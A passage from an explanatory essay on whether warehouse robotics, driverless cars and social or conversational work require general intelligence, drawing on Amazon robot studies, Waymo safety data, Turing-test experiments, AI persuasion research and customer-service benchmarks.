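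Hudson and colleagues credit the hardware's design with making the problem tractable. A person opens the band and shifts the contents with one hand while inserting the item with the other. The robotic system reached nearly human speed by giving each step to a dedicated device, so that the task needed less dexterity. They say they preferred specialised machines to fewer, more general ones because specialised machines can work in parallel and are more reliable.

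*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the reverse operation, in which a robot takes a particular product out of a crowded bin. According to 虎嗅网's account of the paper, the robot's station received 6,561 requests from January to March 2025, all already screened by software as suitable. The robot attempted 5,157 extractions and completed 4,690, which is 90.9% of the attempts but only 71.5% of the requests. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the robot could not deal with the bands or plan a safe pick, for instance when it could not recognise the product or find a place for the suction cup.

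Each of those handovers sent a whole set of shelves on another trip to a human workstation, which may add to congestion. The researchers propose screening requests more accurately, so that fewer unsuitable ones reach the robot. This would improve the figures by making the robot's job easier, and it is probably sensible. Amazon has deployed the system because a robot that takes the awkward top and bottom shelves is useful even if people do the rest.

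*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) tests a method closer to general robot control, a vision-language-action model trained to pack bags into a box. In each trial the robot had a pile of 30 bags and up to a minute to pack each one. The experimenters removed the bag after every attempt, successful or not, so that an error could not block the next attempt. On a production line, somebody would have to deal with the failed bags. Common failures included grasping several bags at once, dropping a bag outside the box and leaving one only partly inserted. Sometimes the robot tried to recover and failed again. The time limit is also much longer than the 11 to 14 seconds of a successful Amazon stow, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

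Amazon tried a machine that combined more jobs. Blue Jay, unveiled in October 2025, had several arms and was supposed to replace several robotic stations with one. Amazon said that Blue Jay could already handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, but dropped it within six months. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes the cancellation to the robot's cost, the difficulty of manufacturing it and trouble fitting it into warehouse work, but also mentions a change in Amazon's plans for its buildings. Amazon told reporters that Blue Jay was a prototype and that other projects would use its technology, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. Handling three quarters of item types was not enough to save Blue Jay, but one cancelled prototype can't show that combining jobs is a mistake.

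### When would a general robot pay?

The following example, which uses invented figures, shows how variety and reliability together determine the demand. Suppose a factory handles 300,000 parts a year and can choose between a fixed robot, a general robot and human workers.

The fixed robot costs $20,000 a year to own. It handles 150 parts an hour, so it runs for 2,000 hours, at $5 an hour. Each changeover to a new part costs $5,500 for fixtures, programming and lost production. The general robot costs $40,000 a year to own and handles 75 parts an hour, so it runs for 4,000 hours at the same $5. But each changeover costs $500, since a technician only has to show it the new part. Workers cost $90,000 a year and switch between parts at no cost.

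With *N* changeovers a year, the fixed robot costs $30,000 + $5,500*N*. The general robot costs $60,000 + $500*N* + *F*, where *F* is the yearly cost of its failures. For simplicity, this assumes the fixed robot never fails. The general robot is cheaper than the fixed one when *N* > (30,000 + *F*)/5,000, and cheaper than the workers when *N* < (30,000 − *F*)/500.

If the general robot also never fails, it is worth using at any number of changeovers between 6 and 60 a year. Suppose instead that each failure takes two minutes of a worker's time, worth $1.

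| Success rate | Yearly cost of failures | Cheaper than the fixed robot above | Cheaper than workers below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | 6 changeovers | 60 changeovers |
| 99% | $3,000 | 6.6 changeovers | 54 changeovers |
| 95% | $15,000 | 9 changeovers | 30 changeovers |
| 90% | $30,000 | 12 changeovers | never |

As the general robot becomes less reliable, it takes more changeovers for it to be cheaper than the fixed robot, and fewer for workers to be cheaper than both. Below a success rate of about 92%, the general robot isn't the cheapest choice at any number of changeovers. The factory would then use a fixed robot for long runs and people for short ones, roughly as factories do now.

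The cost of each failure matters as much as the failure rate. If a failure costs $5 because it damages the part or stops the line, the general robot needs a success rate above about 98.4% to pay at all. Amazon's stowing robot shows why failures that only lose time should be counted separately from those that need a person to fix. The robot loses just under 20 seconds on average when it can't insert an item but keeps hold of it, whereas a person has to deal with an item that ends up on the floor. Hudson and colleagues therefore expect further expansion to require a "disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

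Some of the AI that makes general robots possible will also make specialised ones cheaper to set up. IFR says that easier programming and integration are already reducing the cost of installing robots. If better tools cut the fixed robot's changeover cost from $5,500 to $3,000, even a perfectly reliable general robot needs more than 12 changeovers a year to cost less, twice as many as before.

### How much generality do buyers need?

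Factories and warehouses create demand for robots that adapt, and the demand is growing. Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to expand the use of Vulcan, its picking and stowing system, in 2027. However, most of this demand is for robots that can handle many different objects. A robot that can pick up any of a million products is much more general than a welding arm, but it doesn't have to write software or understand a contract. Even a robot that learned to handle each new part in five minutes could still be very bad at everything outside the factory.

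The size of a task also affects which machine a buyer wants. If 29,000 people do a task, a company can afford to design special grippers, shelves and software for it, as Amazon has done. A general robot has the greatest advantage in the thousands of jobs each too small to justify such a design. Those jobs may add up to a huge market, but they are spread across many customers, and a supplier must make the robot reliable for each customer with little engineering on site.

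Warehouses create some demand for general models indirectly. Dresser says that Sparrow, an Amazon robot arm that handles unpackaged products, uses foundation models to cope with their variety, which reduces the need to write rules for each product. The next version of Proteus, a robot that moves carts, is meant to take instructions in ordinary language. According to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*, it was still in laboratory tests in June 2026, and deployment in Europe was expected in the first half of 2027. Robots like these add to the revenue that can support general models, though probably as one source among many.

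Industrial robotics has been less useful as a source of methods and data. Robin had handled more than 2 billion packages by 2023, but that record covers only one kind of action. The model that predicts whether a stow will succeed uses decision trees and measurements chosen by engineers, such as the gap between the item and the top of the bin. It raised the stowing rate by about 7%, but Hudson and colleagues warn that they must keep collecting new training data as the robot's movements change. A model that goes out of date when its own robot changes is unlikely to help a different robot, let alone a system that does legal research. The recordings of images and forces may be more reusable than the models trained on them.

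Most factory work is also a poor test of general intelligence, because engineers can change the work to suit the robot. Robots stow products at close to human speed with a metal plank and prepared movements. Repair would be a better test, since a technician may need to combine knowledge of the machine with careful handling and a theory about the fault. But the factory has a cheaper option, which is to buy machines made of replaceable modules and swap a broken module without finding out why it failed.

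## Does driving require general intelligence?

Driving is a better candidate than factory work for a practical job that requires general intelligence. A factory owner can choose the machines and fence off the floor, but a car company can't control the street or the pedestrians, cyclists, road crews and other drivers on it. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in about fifteen American cities, which provides a good deal of evidence on the question.

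### Why might driving be AI-complete?

Most driving is routine. The argument that unrestricted driving is AI-complete is based on the rest, which involves rare events, other people's intentions, and rules that a sensible driver sometimes breaks.

Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, took his examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where many one-way streets are too narrow to pass a stopped vehicle. Whether to honk depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A gentle honk works on a driver who is texting, which can often be seen from behind by the tilt of the head. It does nothing if a parcel driver is inside a building collecting a signature, and it is rude if someone is helping a frail person into a car outside a home for the elderly. A driver stuck behind a garbage truck does best to take the next side street, because the truck will stop again every few yards.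 Waiting is better behind a delivery truck, which will probably drive for a while before its next stop.

Brooks once reached the end of his street and found that construction had closed the only legal turn. He had no legal way out, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Police officers also direct drivers to break the usual rules when they wave cars through a red light or onto a sidewalk. A self-driving car should obey an officer in a raincoat, but not the same gesture from a teenager or an annoyed delivery driver.

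Some people will also try to exploit the car. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), lists ways to attack it, such as boxing it in, throwing paint at its cameras or posing as a road worker to rob it. A machine that follows every rule would be much worse than a person at protecting itself. One commenter had heard that drivers in Karachi waiting at a red light on a quiet road will drive off if a motorcycle pulls up beside them, in case the rider is a mugger.

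In all these cases the right action depends on what other people want, and people can want almost anything. If so, a car that could drive everywhere would need much of the understanding of people that we associate with general intelligence.

Another reply to the post is that people don't handle such attacks especially well either, and that designers could copy what drivers do instead of what the law says. A further reply is that a car only needs to make the kind of decision that people make in a few seconds. Brooks's blocked street is a counterexample because it took some thought, but he had time to think, and a car in that position could wait and ask a person for help. The car itself only has to understand situations that are both unfamiliar and urgent. Even some of those need little understanding. For example, braking is usually a good response to an object falling off a truck, whatever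 the object is.

### Do slow cars mean slow AGI?

Brooks made a weaker claim than AI-completeness in his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He wrote that a self-driving car does not need human-level intelligence, but that a machine with human-level intelligence should certainly be able to drive. Driving is therefore a lower bound on general AI. Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". If Urmson was right, general AI could not arrive before about 2049, and Brooks thought it would take much longer because he considered driving a very low bound.

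The logic is valid if general AI includes driving, because general AI then can't be more likely to exist by a given year than a machine that can drive anywhere. But Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't include driving, so general AI as they define it could come first. Since 2019, AI systems have become very good at programming and mathematics, while Level 5 cars still don't exist.

Urmson's estimate is also doubtful support for the argument. One of Brooks's readers found an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. That sounds like the time needed to replace the cars on the road, which would take decades even if perfect software already existed. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, but the quoted words don't mention it. A bound on general AI also has to be based on when a machine can drive, regardless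 of how many people own one.

A more basic problem is that the inequality works in both directions. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of general AI by 2035, and that it would be able to drive, must also give at least a 30% chance to a car that can drive anywhere by then. Brooks used the inequality to argue from pessimism about cars to pessimism about general AI, but an optimist about general AI could use it to argue for optimism about cars. Urmson's forecast decides between these arguments only if he had already allowed for the chance that general AI would arrive early and solve driving. As an expert on cars, he was probably forecasting only how car technology would develop.

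### Where do driverless cars operate?

Brooks also set out conditions for calling something an autonomous taxi. It must have no safety driver, share ordinary streets with human drivers, and carry paying members of the public to destinations they choose. He wrote that, in 2019, no trial on public roads anywhere had run without a safety driver.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since met all three. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It reached 14 cities on 2 September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Later that month, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported 15 cities and more than 4,000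 cars. The company provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

California's regulator publishes more detailed figures. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but it drove 47.9% of its miles in the state that quarter without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

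Tesla opened its own robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Comparing their safety with Waymo's requires crash counts and miles driven, rather than just ride totals. American companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crashes from several companies and could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its driverless mileage.

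### How safe are Waymo's cars?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the five metropolitan areas where it compares its crashes with those of human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

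The human figures come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies report even slight contact, so the researchers kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was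 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics cited by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking can explain only part of the difference. Waymo says it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent models driven by people.

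Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a criticism that matters more for general intelligence. He argues that such totals can play down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams, Infobae reports. A car that stops in the middle of the road because it can't interpret the situation delays everyone behind it, but if nobody is hurt, the injury statistics don't change.

### Does Level 4 avoid the problem?

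Waymo's cars are Level 4, so the company decides where and when they drive. Human drivers map the streets before it opens a service in a new city, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The map shows where lanes and junctions should be, so the car has less to work out while driving. Limiting the service area keeps the cars off roads the company has not prepared for. The cities in Waymo's safety comparison also have hardly any snow.

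The company can also withdraw its cars from a situation they handle badly, whereas a person who finds roadworks confusing still has to get home. tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the company stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars dealt with construction zones. Hubbard says that freeway trips began to return gradually at the end of July.

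When a Waymo car meets something unusual, it can contact a member of staff, who gives it more information about the scene. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement still counts as autonomous by industry standards. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, suspected that people were more involved than passengers realise. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, but added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

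Remote staff in California helped Waymo's stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, Hubbard reports. That is about four times for every hundred rides. If each stop took two minutes of a helper's time and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, the helpers would have worked about 5,400 hours while the cars drove for 2.2 million hours, or one hour of help for about every 410 hours of driving. At ten minutes a stop, it would be one hour for about every 80. Waymo would also have to pay people to wait for calls, but at these rates nobody could be driving the cars remotely for more than a small part of the time.

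Maps, service areas and remote staff help self-driving cars in the same way that fences, fixtures and standby workers let factory robots manage without much intelligence. But they simplify driving much less than a fixture simplifies welding. A map can't show that a child is about to run across a crosswalk. Even inside the service area, Waymo's cars have to predict what other road users will do at every junction, and they do it well enough to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

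So Level 4 solves a large part of the driving problem and avoids the rest. How much it avoids should become clearer as the service areas grow. If each new city required as much work as Phoenix did, the system would be a collection of local solutions. Waymo opened its first four cities over about four years and roughly eleven more in the next two. More money and more cars must account for some of the faster expansion, but expanding that fast would have been difficult if little of what the system learned in one city worked in the next.

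### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Rare events make driving hard to test as well as hard to do. If a car has a constant rate of fatal failures, *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). The highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%, which means *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

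In a 2016 report, *Driving to Safety*, the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to GlobalSpec. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

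Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, according to its safety update, so it must have passed 275 million in early July 2026. But its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. This crash should count even though the Waymo car was struck from behind, because the human death rate includes similar crashes. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. If there were no other deaths, Waymo would reach that distance in the spring of 2027.

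Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. With *N* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*N* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, the figure GlobalSpec gives from RAND's report. Driving that far at 4 million miles a week would take 42 years. Showing that driverless cars have a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 5 billion miles by RAND's estimate, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Its results for injuries are much firmer because injuries are common and the difference from human drivers is large.

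These calculations depend on what one counts. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, this would raise the 275 million miles to about 290 million. A national rate also includes freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but each software update may change that rate. Driving in Phoenix, for however many miles, also can't show that a car is safe in snow.

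### Can experience replace understanding?

Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so something that happens to a driver once in a lifetime happens to the fleet almost five times a week. The driver has to work out what to do on the spot, while Waymo's engineers can record the event, train the software on it and send the updated software to every car. A large fleet can manage with less general intelligence than a single driver because fewer situations are new to it.

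This works less well if there are very many kinds of rare event. If there were a thousand kinds, each happening once in a billion miles, the fleet would encounter one such event every million miles, or about four a week. Yet after 271 million miles it would have encountered only about 240 of the kinds, and roughly three out of four such events would still be new to it. Nobody knows how closely this matches real driving. If it does match, a driverless car will need either some ability to handle events that no car has encountered or a person to ask.

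### What does Karpathy learn from self-driving cars?

Karpathy uses driving to explain why a good demonstration can come many years before a good product. He described progress to Patel as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same work. A truck from Carnegie Mellon drove itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. He guessed that the team gained two or three nines during his five years at Tesla. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

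His rule is an impression from experience, and the number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's rate of remote help per mile in California corresponds to 2.3 nines, and its rate of injury crashes per mile to 6.2. Matching human drivers at avoiding deaths takes almost eight. The gap between the first two figures shows that it is much easier to make a car that rarely injures anyone than one that rarely needs help. The rate of remote help did not change between the second and third quarters of 2026, though Waymo was expanding at the time, which may have hidden some improvement.

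Karpathy expects the same slow progress wherever mistakes have severe consequences, including in serious software engineering, where one error can expose millions of people's private data. Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which developers can now get from foundation models. Putting AI to work in a new field might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that groundwork foundation models provide, since language models still make many mistakes. Waymo's recent expansion shows that bringing a working system to new cities can go faster than building it, but it doesn't show that a foundation model can supply the initial work in another field.

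He also treats driving as a case study of how automation spreads. He said Waymo's cars were impressive but few and uneconomical, and that they still needed human support. He predicted that more general AI would also enter society gradually, doing some jobs and failing at others, rather than arriving suddenly as a machine that can do everything. The service has grown, but the large share of empty miles in California suggests that his doubts about costs are still partly justified.

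Patel thought that general AI would spread differently from driverless cars. Nobody has to plan how a skilled immigrant will fit into the economy, because immigrants find jobs or start companies themselves. A driverless car needs people to map the city, build the depots, win over the regulators and find the customers. Driving is therefore a good guide to how quickly narrow systems spread, and general systems too for as long as they need similar help, but not to how quickly a system would spread if it could do most of that work itself.

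### How does driving contribute to general AI?

Driving creates a large demand for AI. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars cover less than 0.01% of that. Some of this demand is for generality, because a car that could handle snow, country roads and unmapped streets would have many more customers, and because a car at motorway speed can't wait for remote help. But this is all generality within driving. A taxi company gains nothing from a car that understands contract law, and it gains surprisingly little from eliminating the last requests for remote help if each takes a few minutes of someone's time.

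Work on self-driving cars has produced an enormous record of how people behave on roads, which might help other machines that move among people, but the maps and much of the safety testing are specific to cars. Some developers now build driving models on top of language models, and in those cases general AI contributes to driving rather than the other way around.

Driving within a service area is a poor test of general intelligence, because cars that can do nothing else can already do it. Driving anywhere, in any weather and without help, might still be a good test. A company could check by taking its cars to an unmapped city in winter, switching off remote help, and seeing how often they got stuck. But it has little commercial reason to try this, because it can map the city first and keep a few people on call to help the cars.

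## Does dealing with people require general intelligence?

A self-driving car has to predict what the people around it will do in the next few seconds. A receptionist, teacher or nurse has to work out what someone wants, what they have misunderstood and whether they are upset, sometimes for an hour. Such work seemed to need general intelligence for two reasons. A conversation can turn to any subject, so nobody can list in advance what a machine would have to know. The machine would also have to infer the other person's beliefs, aims and feelings, which change in response to what it says.

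### Why did conversation look like a test of general intelligence?

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) built a test on the first feature. It replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Typing hides the voice and the body. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and in his sample exchange the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by 100, as a person might.

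The game tests general intelligence only if the interrogator uses this freedom. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. This standard is modest, because an interrogator who guessed would be right 50% of the time and five minutes is enough to cover only a few subjects.

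At the end of the paper, Turing asked which fields machines should start with. One option was an abstract activity such as chess. Another was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He didn't know which was right and recommended trying both.

### Did social life make primates intelligent?

The social intelligence hypothesis is that life in groups drove the evolution of primate intelligence. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) observed that apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but he could find no sign that they needed such reasoning to feed themselves in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying others. Evolution tends to remove abilities that an animal doesn't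 need, so apes had to be using their intelligence for something else.

Humphrey argued that apes used their intelligence on each other. An ape gains from keeping its group together and from outmanoeuvring the others in it. He compared this to chess, where each move allows several replies and a good player has to think ahead through them. He also described an evolutionary "ratchet". If clever animals have more offspring, the next generation will face cleverer rivals, which makes intelligence more valuable still. Raiding termite mounds doesn't create this ratchet, because the mounds don't get harder to raid as chimpanzees get cleverer.

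The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell explain in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (2018) that Whiten and Byrne found more than one hypothesis in Humphrey's essay. Complex social life might select for greater general intelligence, or only for better social skills. If social life improves only social skills, it is a poor route to general intelligence even for apes.

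The evidence from animals is mixed. Brain size rises with group size in several families of mammals, but a 2017 study found that diet predicted the relative brain size of primates better than social life did. Woodpeckers that live in groups have smaller brains for their size than solitary ones, but Australian magpies from larger groups did better on a set of cognitive tasks. Dunbar, in *The social brain*, concludes that most of the evidence favours the hypothesis. But Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, writes that his own idea is "no longer tenable" as a complete explanation of differences in animal intelligence. Great apes seem to understand something of what others have in mind, yet many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape. Byrne thinks technical skill in using tools and preparing difficult foods sets apes apart.

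He also argues that animals can manage most of their social lives with good perception and memory. They have to recognise individuals, remember their ranks and keep track of who has helped whom. A young monkey sometimes screams as if under attack, so that its mother drives another monkey away from food. It could have learned this trick from a few coincidences, without any idea of what its mother believes. Computers have plenty of memory, so a machine might handle much of social life in the same way.

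Even if group life did make apes generally intelligent, a machine that deals with people need not be. An ape uses the same brain to handle rivals, find food and raise its young, while engineers can train a system for one kind of encounter. Humphrey's ratchet does suggest training machines against opponents that keep improving. Developers did this with Go by having programs play against copies of themselves, but the result was still a system for one game. Competition makes a system more skilled, but its skill will be broad only if the game is. Human social life is much broader than Go because people can bargain, joke or lie about anything, which relates to Turing's point about the range of subjects.

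### Have machines passed the Turing test?

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Some models received only background information and a minimal instruction to seem human. Others also had to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

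| System | Persona | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. Without it, interrogators were right 64% of the time, which is well above chance but still meets Turing's prediction that they would be right at most 70% of the time. They were right about ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 77% of the time, which misses his prediction by only seven points.

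The interrogators rarely asked the kinds of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of the 1,023 games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The typical game had eight messages. Some people picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so GPT-4.5 passed partly because its persona instructions were not to show wide knowledge.

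Jones and Bergen object that stylistic tricks can't be the whole explanation, since the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. But that competition doesn't make the questions any harder. They themselves conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly, which seems right.

If researchers write the model's persona, its success might also be partly due to them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, avoided this by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human players and having it write its own role instructions. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a good deal from written Finnish. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times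 and undecided 3 times.

This is a small study, and its margin of error doesn't rule out judges being able to identify the human about two times in three. The long games also had only about five questions each. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were wrong more often than right when they judged by language. Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

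Speech is harder for AI to imitate than typed conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best artificial speaker for a human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real people. In Chinese the figures were 37% and 70%. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. A voice can sound artificial even when the words make sense, so failing to pass as human in speech is as weak a guide to general intelligence as passing in text.

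### Does AI persuade people by understanding them?

Persuasion looks like a better test of social understanding, because a persuader has to find out why someone disagrees and respond to their reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI.

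Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

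A further experiment suggests that the AI's advantage had little to do with understanding people. In the first study, the debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, those with more claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true mattered less. The slower AI also struck people as more human even though it persuaded them less, so being persuasive and seeming human are separate skills.

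The researchers also compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people again about the policies, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to almost nothing.

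The AI did need broad knowledge, because it had to argue for ten different policies and answer whatever objections people raised. It also matched coached debaters at their own pace, which is impressive and suggests that it was no worse than they were at whatever else matters in a short text conversation. But the conversations were between strangers and lasted about 15 minutes, whereas a manager or doctor has to persuade the same people again later, when they know whether the earlier advice was good.

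### What does customer service require?

A customer-service agent has to complete tasks as well as talk. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra published a benchmark for this, *τ-bench* (tau-bench). The model under test plays an agent for a shop or an airline, with access to a database and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. The model succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Humphrey had suggested a similar test of social skill in 1976, in which the partner might be a "social robot" that responds to what the subject does.

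When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. It solved fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight of eight attempts. A 2025 successor to the benchmark added phone faults, where the agent has to guide the customer through steps such as changing a setting. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 97% of these, and that no model had solved more than 49% two months earlier. If each conversation has an independent 97% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 78%.

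These results show that models have become much better at following rules, asking for missing information and keeping track of a long exchange. They don't show that the job needs general intelligence, because the written policy limits the job much as a service area limits a driverless taxi. If a request falls outside the policy, the correct action may be to refuse it or pass it to a person. The customers are also simulated, so they have nothing real at stake.

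*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied support staff who dealt with real customers at a software company. The company gave them an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. It introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. Among 5,172 workers, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers became faster and did better work. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

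The researchers think this happened because the tool spread the best workers' habits to the others. Spreading them is valuable, but they amount to knowledge of one company's products and customers. A person still read every suggestion and handled the tool's mistakes, so the study measured how much AI helps people do this work, not whether it could do the work alone.

### Did chat assistants make AI general?

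An airline's agent deals with people all day but needs to know little outside air travel. Breadth is much more useful in a general chat assistant, whose users may ask about tax, a rash, a computer program or a quarrel with a sister. A company that sells such an assistant loses customers wherever its model is weak, and the market is large. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots at hundreds of millions a week. Of all the uses of AI considered so far, general chat assistants create the clearest demand for generality.

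GPT-3 already had the breadth that comes from predicting text when OpenAI introduced it in 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This order of events counts against the idea that chat assistants made AI general. People had written most of GPT-3's training text for each other, not for a chatbot's customers.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on example answers and on people's rankings of different answers. Many of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though given its size it is unlikely to have known more. The training made its broad abilities useful, but the model had already gained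 most of them from text.

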